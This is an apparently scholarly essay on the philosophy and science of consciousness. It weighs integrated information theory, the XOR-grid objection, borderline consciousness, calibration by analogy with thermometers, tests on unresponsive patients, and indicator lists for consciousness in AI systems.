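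### What is left to disagree about?

Whether Ines and Sam really disagree depends on what experience is. If dualism is true, their agreement about the grid's wiring, behaviour and Φ doesn't settle whether it has experience, and one of them is wrong about that.

Now suppose that experience is a physical property, namely integrated cause-effect structure. Then the list of facts was complete. When Sam agreed that the grid has this structure, he unknowingly agreed that it has experiences, like someone who accepts that a glass contains H2O but denies that it contains water. He and Ines still have a real disagreement about which physical property experience is. That question concerns people as much as the grid, so they could look for evidence in people. If researchers kept finding vivid experiences in people whose brains were poorly integrated at the time, Ines's view would be hard to defend.

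A functionalist such as Dennett would say the disagreement is only about a word. As Chalmers reports his view, once we know what a system can discriminate, what it can report and what it can think about its own states, no real question about its consciousness remains. The grid can't do any of these things. If Ines agrees and still calls it conscious, then on this view she is only using the word differently, and giving the two meanings separate names would end the dispute. Aaronson can't end it this way, because he believes in the hard problem.

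So Ines and Sam can't use the test to avoid the philosophy of mind. They have to know a good deal about what consciousness is before they can tell whether they are arguing about consciousness or only about the word.

### Pain and whale oil

Papineau thinks that experience is physical but that our concept of it is too vague to pick out any one physical property. Suppose researchers found a physical property that people have whenever they report being in pain and never when they deny it. At those times, they would also share a more abstract property, the pattern of causes and effects that this physical process carries out. To find out which of the two is pain, we would need a creature with only one of them, such as a silicon copy of a person with the same organisation.

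If we prick the copy, it will say that it is in pain, but we can't learn from this whether it feels pain, because anything organised like us would say the same whether or not it felt anything. Papineau adds that the same problem could arise between humans. If men's and women's brains used different arrangements of neurons to carry out the same computation, women couldn't rely on men's reports of pain, since the pain might depend on how the neurons are arranged.

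Papineau compares the question about the copy to an example from Ned Block, about an Inuit word for whale oil. Traders brought in a petroleum product that looked and worked just like the natural oil. The old word applied to the new oil if it meant anything with that appearance and use, but not if it meant a particular substance. Probably nothing in the way people had used the word decided between these meanings. Someone who knew all about both oils and still asked whether the new one was *really* whale oil would be looking for an extra ingredient that doesn't exist. Papineau thinks we make this mistake about pain, because we find it so hard not to think of pain as something extra. He therefore doesn't conclude that there is a fact about the copy that we can never know.

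*Illusionism and a posteriori physicalism* similarly suggests that illusionists and physicalists who believe in phenomenal consciousness may agree about all the substantial facts. If so, their disagreement "merely reflects different choices about how best to refine an indeterminate term".

Papineau accepts that the silicon copy definitely feels however it feels. He thinks it is unsettled whether the copy's way of being is enough like ours for our word "conscious" to apply. A natural objection is that there either is or isn't something it is like to be the copy, but he doubts that the phrase "something it is like" draws a sharp line among cats, fish, slugs, plants and stones.

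The grid is a harder case for Papineau's argument than the silicon copy, because the copy shares all of our organisation, whereas the grid shares at most our integrated structure. The meaning of "conscious" would leave it undecided whether the grid is conscious only if integration were still a candidate for what the word refers to after researchers had learned all they could from studying people, and they might rule it out.

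There may also be another way to choose between candidates. *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (Birch, 2022) discusses an example from Carruthers, in which someone says "it's that sort of neighbourhood" about places in her country that are both prosperous and have few guns. To decide what she would mean in a country where the two don't go together, the philosopher Nicholas Shea would look at which property makes her predictions come true. If she correctly expects someone to pick up the litter, and this happens because the area is prosperous, she means prosperous places.

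We make similar predictions about consciousness, for example that people are more likely to remember what they consciously saw. Birch doubts that Shea's idea could help us choose between a function in the brain and the neurons that carry it out, because we can explain the memory equally well in terms of either. But a global workspace and integrated structure aren't related in that way. If broadcasting information through the workspace explained why we remember our experiences, and integration added nothing to the explanation, Shea's idea would count against the claim that the grid is conscious. Tononi could object that this favours theories on which consciousness is a matter of what a system does.

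In a 2019 essay on "alien subjectivity", the philosopher Geoffrey Lee considered beings whose inner states resemble our conscious states without quite being conscious in our sense. He argued that if materialism is true, consciousness may be only one of many similar properties, and not objectively more significant than the others. Perhaps the grid has one of these properties. Ines and Sam could then work out how its states resemble ours, and there might be no further question about whether it is conscious, although there would be if dualism is true.

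### Could something be half conscious?

For Papineau, consciousness is indeterminate because it is unsettled which property we are talking about. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, thinks we are talking about a single obvious property, but that some things neither definitely have it nor definitely lack it, just as some men are borderline cases of baldness.

Schwitzgebel argues that there are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between conscious and unconscious things, or there are borderline cases. He thinks most naturalistic philosophers should reject the first two. A sharp line is hard to defend because most theories explain consciousness by something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information, as in global workspace theory. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, he points out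 that an AI system could make information available to some of its processes and not others, so that the information would, in a sense, be only partly in the workspace.

A defender of the sharp line could say that consciousness begins suddenly, as water freezes. But even water takes a moment to freeze, and we don't see everything else change at once when someone falls asleep or from one species to the next. The defender could instead say that consciousness begins with a tiny glimmer. Schwitzgebel asks which animal could have only a glimmer. A lizard sees its surroundings in some detail, so if it has any visual experience, that experience is presumably more than a single grey dot. He thinks the glimmer answer suits people who are willing to look for experience in very simple systems, including integrated information theorists.

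Borderline consciousness might explain why we can't decide whether snails are conscious, but it does little to explain the disagreement about the grid. Ines's theory puts the grid far above the threshold for consciousness, while a theory that requires a workspace or self-representation puts it far below, because the two theories measure different things.

Many philosophers think that borderline consciousness is impossible. Jonathan Simon gave the most developed argument for this in 2017. As Schwitzgebel presents it, Simon holds that a word is vague only if we can describe a borderline case in a way that shows any competent speaker why it is borderline. We can do this for "bald" by describing a man's hair. But no description of a brain could show that someone is a borderline case of "conscious", because a competent speaker can always imagine a brain like that without any experience. Descriptions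 of experience don't work either. We can describe someone falling asleep, or straining to hear a fading sound, but there might still be an exact moment when the experience stops.

Schwitzgebel replies that people who say they can't imagine a borderline case are usually trying to imagine what it would be like. A borderline state isn't definitely like anything, so they are bound to fail. They are like a child who rejects imaginary numbers because nobody can count 3i sheep. He also thinks we can use a concept successfully without knowing its limits. People in 1500 might have wrongly thought that being alive was all or nothing and that there was a range of cases between lead and gold.

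The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* also uses the example of life. People who believed in a vital force had a reason to think everything was either alive or not. Now that we no longer believe in it, we are happy to call viruses borderline. Our certainty that consciousness is all or nothing may likewise come from a dualism that many of us say we reject.

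Simon's argument has another problem. If we can't tell from a description of a brain that it is a borderline case of consciousness, we can't tell that it is a clear case either, yet people are clearly conscious. Unless there is some reason why borderline cases should be easier to recognise than clear ones, our failure to recognise them is only weak evidence that there aren't any.

### Could we settle it by how we talk?

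Murray Shanahan, a British researcher in AI and robotics, takes a different approach, based on Wittgenstein. He has written about "conscious exotica", possible conscious beings very unlike us. He doesn't think each of them has a hidden inner fact for us to guess at. We learned to talk about consciousness by living with other people and animals. If we met something strange, we could spend time with it, see what it tried to do, and study how it worked. We might then start to call it conscious, or find that such talk didn't catch on. Shanahan doesn't think there is any deeper question about whether the talk is correct.

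This approach gives Ines very little support. Nobody can keep company with a grid of XOR gates or watch it try to do anything, so it is hard to see how people would come to treat it as a fellow creature. The approach supports Sam's verdict, but not his reason for it, because he thought there was a fact about the grid that Ines had got wrong.

People could settle on the wrong usage, though. If everyone agreed that fish feel nothing, perhaps because they enjoyed fishing, their agreement wouldn't stop a hook from hurting a fish. Shanahan could reply that an agreement counts only if it survives close contact with fish and a good understanding of how they work. That condition is sensible, but it is hard to explain why without saying that people who know fish well are more likely to be right about what fish feel. Shanahan's view rules out that explanation.

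### What would two names change?

Sid K, who commented under Aaronson's reply to Tononi, thought that nothing follows from calling the grid conscious. He ended by granting Will that the grid experiences space and asking, "So what?" He thought that calling something conscious must have consequences to be meaningful, though not necessarily moral ones.

This seems too strict. Chalmers gives the example of a dispute about whether the number of odd digits among the first 10^100 digits of pi is odd or even. The dispute is pointless, but it isn't verbal, and one side is right. The dispute about whether the grid experiences empty space may also be pointless without being verbal. Will had suggested that even for fetuses, the important question might be what they are conscious of, not whether they are conscious. He remarked that "can they stare at a wall?" would be no improvement on Jeremy Bentham's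 question about animals, "can they suffer?"

Birch comes to a similar conclusion. He thinks a conscious being's interests deserve priority over those of an unconscious being that behaves the same way, but only if the conscious being's interests register in its experience, for instance because it feels bad when things go wrong. One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Andrew Lee, is an imagined animal whose only experience is of slight brightness. Birch doubts that this experience would give the animal's interests any extra weight. The same seems true of a grid that experiences only empty space. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, holds that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, meaning that things can be good or bad for it. By that standard a conscious grid would be a welfare subject, though it isn't obvious what could be bad for it.

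The simulated person, which would beg us not to switch it off, is a much more serious case. Ines and Sam agree that it is conscious₂ and not conscious₁, but even if they replace these labels with Aaronson's terms, they won't know whether switching it off would harm anyone. To find out, they need to know which property matters, which they can't learn from the names.

The names could even mislead them. "Paradigm-case consciousness" sounds like what we have always cared about, and "IIT consciousness" sounds like a technical measurement. Chalmers notes that whether we apply a word such as "torture" to an act can make a grave difference to how people respond. The civil partnerships that Britain introduced for same-sex couples in 2005 came with nearly all the legal rights of marriage, but many couples who understood this still wanted the word "marriage".

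Philosophers who work on conceptual engineering study how we might improve our concepts, including which words to use for them. Sally Haslanger asks what we want the concepts of race and gender for, and which meanings would serve those purposes best. Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that we have very little control over what our words mean. Even if we had that control, and wanted "conscious" to pick out the things that can suffer, attaching the word to integrated structure or to intelligent behaviour wouldn't determine which of them makes suffering possible.

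But if Papineau is right, there may be nothing to discover about the simulation beyond what Ines and Sam already agree on, and they would still have to decide whether to switch it off. Birch considers several rules for such cases, mostly with fish, birds and octopuses in mind. We could let each person choose how to treat beings whose consciousness is undecided, as long as they were consistent. Or we could treat all such beings as conscious whenever they might suffer, but then we couldn't favour a child, who is definitely conscious, over a machine that isn't definitely conscious. It seems better to protect them all but give priority to those that are definitely conscious.

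Birch objects that the definite cases are just the beings whose brains work like ours. He imagines a species of bird that evolves to think about ethics and forms a concept of consciousness from its own experience. Humans would be an undecided case for the birds, because our brains work differently. By the same rule, the birds could give us lower priority than themselves.

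## How can a theory be extended from people to other systems?

People first trusted instruments that measure temperature because the readings agreed with the sense of touch. We can now use such instruments on things too hot to touch, such as molten iron. To apply a theory of consciousness beyond people, we have to extend it in a similar way, from experiences we can have and report to things that can't report anything.

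### From fingers to thermometers

The philosopher Hasok Chang traces the history of the thermometer in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, divide that history into stages. The first stage is sensations of hot and cold. The second is the thermoscope, a glass tube in which a fluid expands and rises as it warms. A thermoscope has no numbers, so it can show that one bath is warmer than another but not by how much. People trusted thermoscopes because the fluid usually rose when things felt warmer.

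To put numbers on a thermometer, instrument makers needed fixed points, conditions that always occur at the same temperature. They tried melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a hand could bear. Boiling water seemed better, until Jean-André De Luc found that its temperature varies too. He spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out of some water, which then reached 112°C before it boiled. Henry Cavendish recommended measuring the steam instead, because it stays close to 100°C even when the water is hotter.

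Thermometers with the same two fixed points still gave different readings between those points. According to NYU's notes, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. Nobody could check these readings against the true temperature, so in the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same kind with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different glass gave different readings, while the readings of air thermometers matched much better, so he preferred air.

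Thermometers eventually corrected the sense that people had first used to check them. If you move one hand from hot water and the other from cold into the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer shows that the water is the same temperature throughout. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which each stage builds on an earlier one and can correct it. Building a new instrument requires "respect for sensation as a prior standard", but its readings don't always have to match sensation.

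This supports part of what Aaronson said about boiling water and ice, since nobody would have trusted a thermometer that contradicted touch nearly everywhere. But we can't touch the Moon to feel how hot it is, as we can with bathwater, and thermometer makers never had to respect anyone's opinion about the Moon's temperature. Similarly, each of us feels our own toothache in something like the way we feel the heat of bathwater, but we have only an opinion about whether the grid is conscious.

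### Checking what people say they saw

In a typical experiment on conscious vision, a square or a diamond flashes on a screen and another image quickly covers it. Participants press one button to say which shape it was and another to say whether they saw it or guessed. Only the second answer is about their experience, and the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that we have nothing to check such answers against.

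The first kind of answer at least gives a good measure of performance. Suppose the task is to say whether a faint picture is present. Researchers often use the score

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is how often you say yes when the picture is there, F is how often you say yes when it isn't, and z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone with an H of 84% and an F of 16% scores about 2. A more cautious person with an H of 50% and an F of 2% also scores about 2. They are equally good at detecting the picture, although the cautious one says yes about half as often.

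Michel argues in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* that we can use two imperfect measures to check each other, as people did with touch and thermoscopes for temperature. He relies on two modest principles, that the better you see something, the more likely you are to be conscious of it, and that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. For example, if a large picture of a squirrel appears for three seconds, people's performance and reports should agree. If they don't, we should distrust the way we collected the reports.

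Reports and performance conflict in people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex. They deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, but can say what is there more often than they would by chance. Michel distrusts performance in this case because people who were seeing something could probably tell. A method of collecting reports that matches performance in easy cases and also makes sense of blindsight is therefore the better measure. Michel thinks nothing about consciousness prevents researchers from calibrating their methods, but not that they have finished doing so.

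The philosopher Andy Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees with that conclusion but thinks the comparison with thermometers leaves out the difficult part. We know that touch has misled us about the lukewarm water because the water can't be both warm and cool. But people with blindsight consistently say they see nothing, so their reports don't contradict each other. Believing their reports over their performance may be as arbitrary as believing one of two equally reliable friends who disagree about whether it is raining. Another worry is that we trust performance as a sign of experience only because the two go together in our own case, so it seems odd to let performance overrule anyone's report of an experience.

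Mckilliam proposes looking for the best explanation of all the evidence together. Some people say they have no mental images. If you imagine green stripes and then look at green stripes with one eye and red stripes with the other, you are more likely to see the green ones first, but this effect is almost absent in people who report no images. Their pupils also don't respond to imagined brightness, and frightening stories make them sweat less. If someone insists that their images are vivid but shows none of these effects, and the equipment is working, the best explanation may be that they are wrong about their own imagination. The opposite case is harder, because someone who shows the effects but denies having images might have unconscious ones.

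If this works, measurements will have corrected the reports they started from, as thermometers corrected judgments of temperature made by touch. But researchers can do this with people because they have several ways of measuring the same thing. With only one method, a large error can go unnoticed. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood, whose kilns were far too hot for mercury thermometers, measured their heat by how much small pieces of clay shrank. He assumed that the clay shrank evenly and calculated that cast iron melts at nearly 10,000°C, when the true figure is about 1,200°C. Others discovered the mistake because different methods, such as measuring the expansion of platinum, gave much lower results. If a theory of consciousness makes a similar mistake about grids, we have no second method that would reveal it.

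### Roses and potato chips

Chalmers told Aaronson that if a theory is the simplest one that predicts all our clear data about consciousness, we should believe its predictions even about systems we can't check.

Peli Grietzer had already described a theory like this in a comment on Aaronson's first post, after Aaronson asked what could possibly convince him that a bag of potato chips was conscious. Suppose a simple theory lets us correctly calculate from someone's brain activity that they are smelling roses, and it gets other experiences right too. We then apply it to a bag of potato chips, and it implies that the bag is having an experience too.

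Aaronson called this "a very good example" and accepted that such a theory would be evidence that the chips were conscious, and would even let us calculate what they were thinking about. This is a significant concession, because he had just argued that anyone who called the chips conscious must mean something else by the word. If success with roses can be evidence that chips are conscious, the meaning of "conscious" doesn't rule out conscious chips.

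He doubted that anyone could find such a theory, because it would need a mathematical definition of "rose" that didn't simply refer to the brain state. Even the number 17 seemed too hard to define, because a brain represents it so messily. Grietzer replied that physicists have no mathematical definition of a boy throwing a ball into a hoop either, but their laws still apply to the throw. Grietzer imagined researchers spending a century on rough theories of how brain states relate to experiences, and then finding a fundamental theory that explained why the rough ones worked.

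A sceptic could accept a theory that succeeds in people but add that only living brains have experiences. This would change none of the theory's predictions about people, so the only objection to the addition is that it is unnecessary. That objection is reasonable, and physicists reason similarly when they apply the law of gravity to distant galaxies. But the simplest theory of a limited range of cases can fail outside that range. Someone who had studied water only between 20°C and 80°C would naturally conclude that it always shrinks as it cools, but below 4°C it expands as it cools.

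A condition that excludes the grid sometimes helps explain human experience. A theory also has to explain why people don't experience the briefly flashed picture on Schwitzgebel's list. If global workspace theory explains this best, then a theory of consciousness has to include the workspace, and a grid without one has no experience. Chalmers's criterion could therefore count for or against the grid being conscious, depending on what explains the difference between conscious and unconscious processes in people.

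### How easy is it to fit the facts?

Tononi's evidence included the patients without a cerebellum and the finding that cutting the connection between the brain's two hemispheres seems to divide one consciousness into two. To test how well such evidence supports a theory, Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, invented a rival called Circular Coordinated Message Theory. On this theory, consciousness is information travelling around a system in loops. The amount of consciousness, called Omicron, is the circulation in the whole system minus the circulation that remains when we divide the system in the least damaging way.

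Omicron gives the same results as Φ. Each half of a divided brain still has many loops, so there are two conscious systems, and the cerebellum has few connections between its modules, so it has little circulation. Cerullo concluded that explaining these cases did little to support Tononi's theory, because a theory he had made up around a trivial property could explain them too.

Cerullo meant his theory to be silly, but it may be less so than he intended, since the neuroscientist Victor Lamme has long defended a theory on which conscious vision depends on signals returning to earlier visual areas. Even so, the example shows that two theories can agree about the brain and disagree about other systems. In a ring of a million gates, each copying the one before it, all the information circulates and a cut stops it, so on a natural reading of Cerullo's definition, Omicron rises as the ring gets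 longer. On the 2022 version of integrated information theory, lengthening a ring doesn't make it more integrated. Studying a patient without a cerebellum can't show which theory is right about rings.

By Chalmers's standard, neither theory yet justifies conclusions about rings or grids. Cerullo gave no formula for Omicron, and nobody has used Φ to predict that someone is smelling roses. Matching the exact experiences of many people would be much harder than matching two facts about brain anatomy, so a made-up theory would be much less likely to succeed.

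### Commander Data

In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002), Ned Block described a problem that could remain even after we had an excellent theory of human consciousness. His example was Commander Data, the android from Star Trek. In Block's version, Data thinks and acts as we do in the terms of everyday psychology, but his brain works on entirely different physical principles.

Suppose we discover the physical basis of consciousness in humans. Data lacks that basis, but he might be conscious on a different physical basis. As with Papineau's silicon copy, his saying that he is conscious doesn't settle whether he is. Block argues that we have no evidence either way, and no idea what would count as a good reason to believe that Data is conscious or that he isn't. This problem arises for people who think consciousness is physical but don't define it by its functions.

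Chalmers's criterion of simplicity might not help, because theories can be simple in different ways. A theory that ties consciousness to functions is simple because it doesn't have to mention neurons, while one that ties it to a single physical process is simple because it gives consciousness one underlying nature. Both could make the same predictions about people.

Chalmers has a separate argument that experience depends on function. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with tiny machines that do the same job. If the machines can't support experience, it must either vanish when one particular neuron is replaced or fade gradually while the person goes on saying that everything looks as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible. Cerullo uses the argument against Tononi. In Cerullo's version, the machines send their calculations by radio to a computer in which signals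 travel only forward, so Φ falls to zero.

People can be badly wrong about their own experience, though. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind because of brain damage, but they insist that they can see, and they describe things that aren't there. Chalmers could answer that the person in his example has no such damage and reasons perfectly well, which makes a mistake about their own experience less plausible but still possible.

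We take seriously the possibility that Data is conscious because he shares our functions. The grid has neither our functions nor our biology, so the only reason to think it is conscious is a theory that identifies consciousness with a structure it shares with us.

### Why more evidence may not bring people together

Researchers also disagree about which theories are worth considering. In an essay on whether garden snails are conscious, Schwitzgebel (2020) notes that some leading theorists attribute experience to particles while others deny it to dogs. Most people reject both views because they are more certain that dogs have experiences and protons don't than they could be of any philosophical argument. The common-ground problem, as Schwitzgebel calls it, is that building a theory requires a rough idea of how widespread consciousness is, and people who start with very different ideas may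 reasonably reject each other's theories.

His examples include integrated information theory. Someone who starts out believing that consciousness is rare could admire the theory and still think it measures something other than consciousness. This is close to what Aaronson recommended, but it doesn't depend on any claim about what "conscious" means.

Evidence can normally overcome a disagreement like this. Suppose Ana thinks there is an even chance that simple networks of gates have experiences, while Ben puts the chance at one in 10,000. They then find a result that is ten times as likely if such networks have experiences as if they don't. Ana should now be about 91% confident that they do, and Ben should put the chance at about one in 1,000. After three more independent results of the same strength, Ben should think the chances are about even.

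But results from people may not be of this kind. If Ben accepts the sceptic's version of the theory, on which only living brains have experiences, he expects the same results from people as Ana does. However many they collect, Ben has no reason to change his mind about gates unless he already thinks his version is arbitrary, and he and Ana disagree about whether excluding gates is arbitrary.

Theories with less extreme results have the same problem. Zohar Bronfman, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka listed several features of consciousness, such as flexible goals and a sense of one's body as distinct from the world. They argued that animals capable of a certain kind of open-ended learning have all these features. On their account, insects are conscious but the sea hare, a large sea slug, isn't. Schwitzgebel asks why a minimal experience should require flexible goals, and he doubts that anyone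 inclined to think snails are conscious will accept the list.

He adds that nearly all our reports of experience come from one species. If consciousness in people depends on signals returning to earlier brain areas, we can look for something similar in a snail, which has about 60,000 central neurons. We will probably find signals that resemble ours only in some ways, and the snail can't tell us which similarities matter.

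### What hepatitis can teach

Some philosophers think we can make progress without first choosing a theory, by following the way medical researchers learned to detect diseases. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from jaundice, fever and an examination of the abdomen. Bayne and Shea recount in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds* that doctors then noticed two patterns. In one, the disease spread in outbreaks, apparently through contaminated food or water. In the other, it took longer to appear and had no obvious source, though researchers later connected it with blood transfusions. Researchers eventually found that different viruses caused the two patterns. Doctors now test for the viruses, and the tests can overrule a diagnosis based on symptoms.

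Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne had applied this idea to unresponsive patients in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness* (2010). The method has four steps:

1. Collect signs that seem to go with consciousness, such as describing what you see, acting deliberately and remembering events.
2. Find out which signs come and go together, as people fall asleep or as a picture becomes too faint to see.
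3. If they cluster, look for whatever causes the clustering.
4. Test for that cause in cases where the ordinary signs are missing or disagree.

We might find no cluster, or several. In that case "consciousness" may not name a natural kind, a category whose members share an underlying nature. The method resembles the theory that samples of water fix what "water" refers to, but as a research method it doesn't require agreement on how "consciousness" gets its meaning. Bayne and Shea point out that it doesn't require materialism either. A dualist can use it if experience always accompanies some physical property.

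They prefer it to three alternatives. Some researchers replace "consciousness" with something easier to measure, such as the availability of information throughout the brain, but they may then no longer be studying consciousness. Others look for measures that match our ordinary signs of consciousness, but we could never use such a measure to correct those signs. We could use a measure derived from a particular theory to correct them, but only people who accept the theory would accept the correction.

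Studies of unresponsive patients show how the method works. After a severe brain injury, some people open their eyes and appear to wake and sleep but never respond to instructions. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues asked one such patient to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through her house. According to *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, her brain activity was indistinguishable from that of healthy volunteers doing the same. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues used these two tasks to ask another patient questions. He imagined tennis for one answer and the rooms of a house for the other, and answered five of the six questions correctly.

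Doctors rely on visible responses because they normally go with understanding, memory and deliberate action. Here the scan detected understanding, memory and deliberate action without a visible response. Five correct answers are hard to explain as a reflex to the word "tennis". A damaged connection to the muscles would explain why the visible response was missing.

In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues also looked for something closer to the underlying cause. They measured how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse was in 150 people who could say, at the time or later, whether they had been having experiences. They used the results to set a cut-off, then tested 43 patients in a vegetative state, nine of whom scored above it. Because the cut-off came from people who could report their experiences, there is some reason to think that these nine were conscious, though none of them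 could confirm it.

A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. In a study that Yelena Bodien and colleagues published in 2024, brain recordings showed that 60 of 241 patients who didn't visibly follow instructions were following them mentally. But only 43 of 112 patients who visibly followed instructions passed the same kind of test, so it missed most of the people it should have detected. *Tests for Consciousness in Humans and Beyond* (2024), by Bayne and colleagues, recommends judging each test partly by how often it makes each kind of mistake, and developing tests by repeated steps of the kind Bayne and Shea describe, starting with people whose consciousness is not in doubt.

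Ian Phillips doubts that researchers agree enough about the signs of consciousness for the method to get started. Bayne and Shea answer that nearly everyone accepts verbal reports and deliberate action, and that researchers who start with different signs may still find the same cause. Davoody Beni (2026), in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning*, objects that the method can't be neutral between theories, because it relies on finding the best explanation and we judge explanations by what we already believe. That seems true, but doctors also had beliefs about disease before they found the viruses. Relying on prior beliefs is a problem mainly if those beliefs are the ones in dispute.

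A different objection is that we may have sorted the original examples wrongly. Suppose you have many brief experiences you can't report. Researchers would classify them as unconscious, so the cluster they found would include only reportable experiences. The method might then lead them to the cause of reportability rather than the cause of consciousness, with no sign of the mistake.

### How far does the method reach?

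The signs of consciousness we find in people may depend on being human. Bayne and Shea compare this with nitrogen, which is a gas under ordinary conditions. Once chemists understood nitrogen, they could see that being a gas depends on temperature and pressure, and that liquid nitrogen is still nitrogen. Similarly, if we knew how consciousness produces its signs in people, we might see that a certain type of neuron is only how consciousness happens to work in mammals.

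Researchers can look for the same cluster of signs in animals. Jonathan Birch has suggested finding out which kinds of learning become easier for people when they consciously perceive something, such as connecting two events separated by a short gap. We could then test whether bees have these abilities and whether they lose them all together when an image is quickly covered. Losing several at once would be more convincing evidence of consciousness than learning well alone.

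But first researchers have to know that consciousness helps people with these tasks. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel explains that Michel has challenged the inference from this kind of learning in people to consciousness in animals. Michel argues that a consciously seen picture usually produces a stronger signal in the brain, so the stronger signal, rather than consciousness, might explain the learning. Schwitzgebel thinks that most of Michel's challenge succeeds, but he disputes this argument.

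AI systems present the opposite difficulty from unresponsive patients, because many show signs of consciousness too easily. A language model has learned from human writing that includes descriptions of pain and the smell of roses, so it could describe these experiences convincingly whether or not it had them. Researchers can look instead at how the system works inside, but they need some idea of what to look for.

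In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 indicator properties drawn from several scientific theories. The indicators from global workspace theory include specialised modules, a workspace with limited capacity, and a way of broadcasting its contents back to all the modules. One indicator from higher-order theories is a process that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise. No single indicator proves that a system is conscious, but a system with more of them is a better candidate. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate, though they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators.

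The newer version, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), co-written by Chalmers, presents this as a method for adjusting our estimate of how likely a system is to be conscious. If you give workspace theory a 30% chance of being right, and a system clearly meets all its conditions, you should give the system at least a 30% chance of being conscious. Meeting only one condition should count for much less. The list can change as researchers propose new theories or find evidence against old ones.

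This lets people who favour different theories work together, but it doesn't remove the common-ground problem. The 2023 list left out Tononi's integrated information theory because Butlin, Long and colleagues assumed for their report that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. A grid of XOR gates does badly on the list because it has no workspace and doesn't monitor its own perceptions. If we added integrated information theory, someone who gave it a 5% chance of being right would have to give a large enough grid at least a 5% chance of being conscious. The theory would also count against consciousness in every AI system running on an ordinary computer.

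Researchers using the natural-kind method can't begin with the grid, because it has none of the signs of consciousness. They could apply the method to the grid only after finding what causes those signs in people. If the cause turned out to be integrated structure, the grid might be like someone who carries the hepatitis virus but feels well, and whose infection can be found by a blood test but not by examining the abdomen. But a test tube can also contain the virus without having hepatitis, because hepatitis is what happens when the virus infects a liver. Similarly, even if integrated structure were behind every human experience, we would still have to find out whether it is the experience itself or only produces experience inside a brain.

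## What has become of integrated information theory's claim?

Tononi could avoid implying that the grid is conscious by no longer claiming that a high Φ is enough for consciousness. He could still claim that everything conscious has a high Φ, while allowing that other things may have one too, just as a candle flame needs oxygen but oxygen can be present without a flame. Griffith recommended this change in letters to Aaronson in June 2014. He wrote that Tononi might have to "wash his hands of sufficiency claims" for hard scientists ever to accept the theory, a remark Aaronson gladly quoted.

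A commenter called Patrick thought that the objections from intuition would then disappear. Aaronson replied that his milder objection, about systems that behave identically, would remain. Under the theory, a simulated brain might be conscious if it ran on a two-dimensional grid of gates, but certainly not if it ran on a Turing machine with a single long tape.

The weaker claim is also less useful, because it would let us conclude that something isn't conscious but never that something is. We couldn't use it to show that an unresponsive patient with a high Φ was having experiences. Tononi has kept the stronger claim. Other researchers have separated Φ from that claim, either to attack the theory or to keep the parts they can use.

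### A case of mistaken identity

In *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021), Bjorn Merker, Kenneth Williford and David Rudrauf argued that Φ measures how effectively a network of differentiated parts transfers information across the whole network, a real property that Tononi has mistaken for consciousness. Power grids, gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks can all transfer information this way, so the theory has to count them as conscious. Merker and his co-authors complained that Tononi embraces this consequence when he should treat it as evidence against his theory.

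The complaint sounds like Aaronson's, but it doesn't depend on what the word "consciousness" means. A detective can arrest the wrong person without misunderstanding the word "burglar". Similarly, Tononi could mean the same thing by "consciousness" as everyone else and have mistaken something that merely accompanies it in the cortex for consciousness itself.

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 23 commentaries on the article. In one of them, *IIT, half masked and half disfigured*, Tononi, Boly and colleagues (2022) replied that their account of experience "has nothing to do with 'information transfer'" and that only select physical systems can be conscious.

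They seem to be right about information transfer. A network whose signals travel only forward can carry a message from one end to the other with a Φ of zero, while a silent grid that carries no messages may have an enormous Φ. Social networks are a doubtful example too, because under the theory, a group isn't conscious if its members are more integrated than it is. But even if Φ doesn't measure information transfer, it may not measure consciousness. Merker and his co-authors could drop the word "transfer" and still ask why a power grid with the right causal structure should feel anything.

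### Keeping the measurements

Other critics wanted to keep much of the research that the theory had inspired. In *The strength of weak integrated information theory* (2022), Mediano, Rosas and colleagues distinguished a strong version of the theory from a weak one. Tononi's strong version identifies consciousness with integrated information in any physical system. Researchers using the weak version look for features of brain activity that accompany experience and help to explain it. The weak version doesn't require integrated information to be sufficient or necessary for consciousness, so it gives up even more than Griffith recommended. It also makes claims only about brains, so it has no implications for the grid.

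The two versions also use different measures. Calculating Φ involves treating every state the system could be in as equally likely. Researchers who follow the weak version use the states that a brain actually passes through. A silent grid that nobody disturbs stays in one state, so the second kind of measure would give it a value of zero, however many gates it had.

The most successful practical measure is the perturbational complexity index, which scores the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Researchers turn the recorded response into a table of zeros and ones, count the distinct patterns in it, and compare the result with what random data would give. The response is more complex in people who are conscious, and it usually spreads further.

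Casarotto and her colleagues used this index in 2016. Their cut-off of 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1, correctly sorted all 150 people they had used to set it. Besides the patients in a vegetative state, they tested 38 in a minimally conscious state, who show brief or inconsistent signs of awareness, and 36 of them scored above the cut-off. That compares well with the tests in Bodien's study, which missed most of the patients who visibly followed instructions. The magnetic pulse also has the advantage that patients don't have to understand or do anything.

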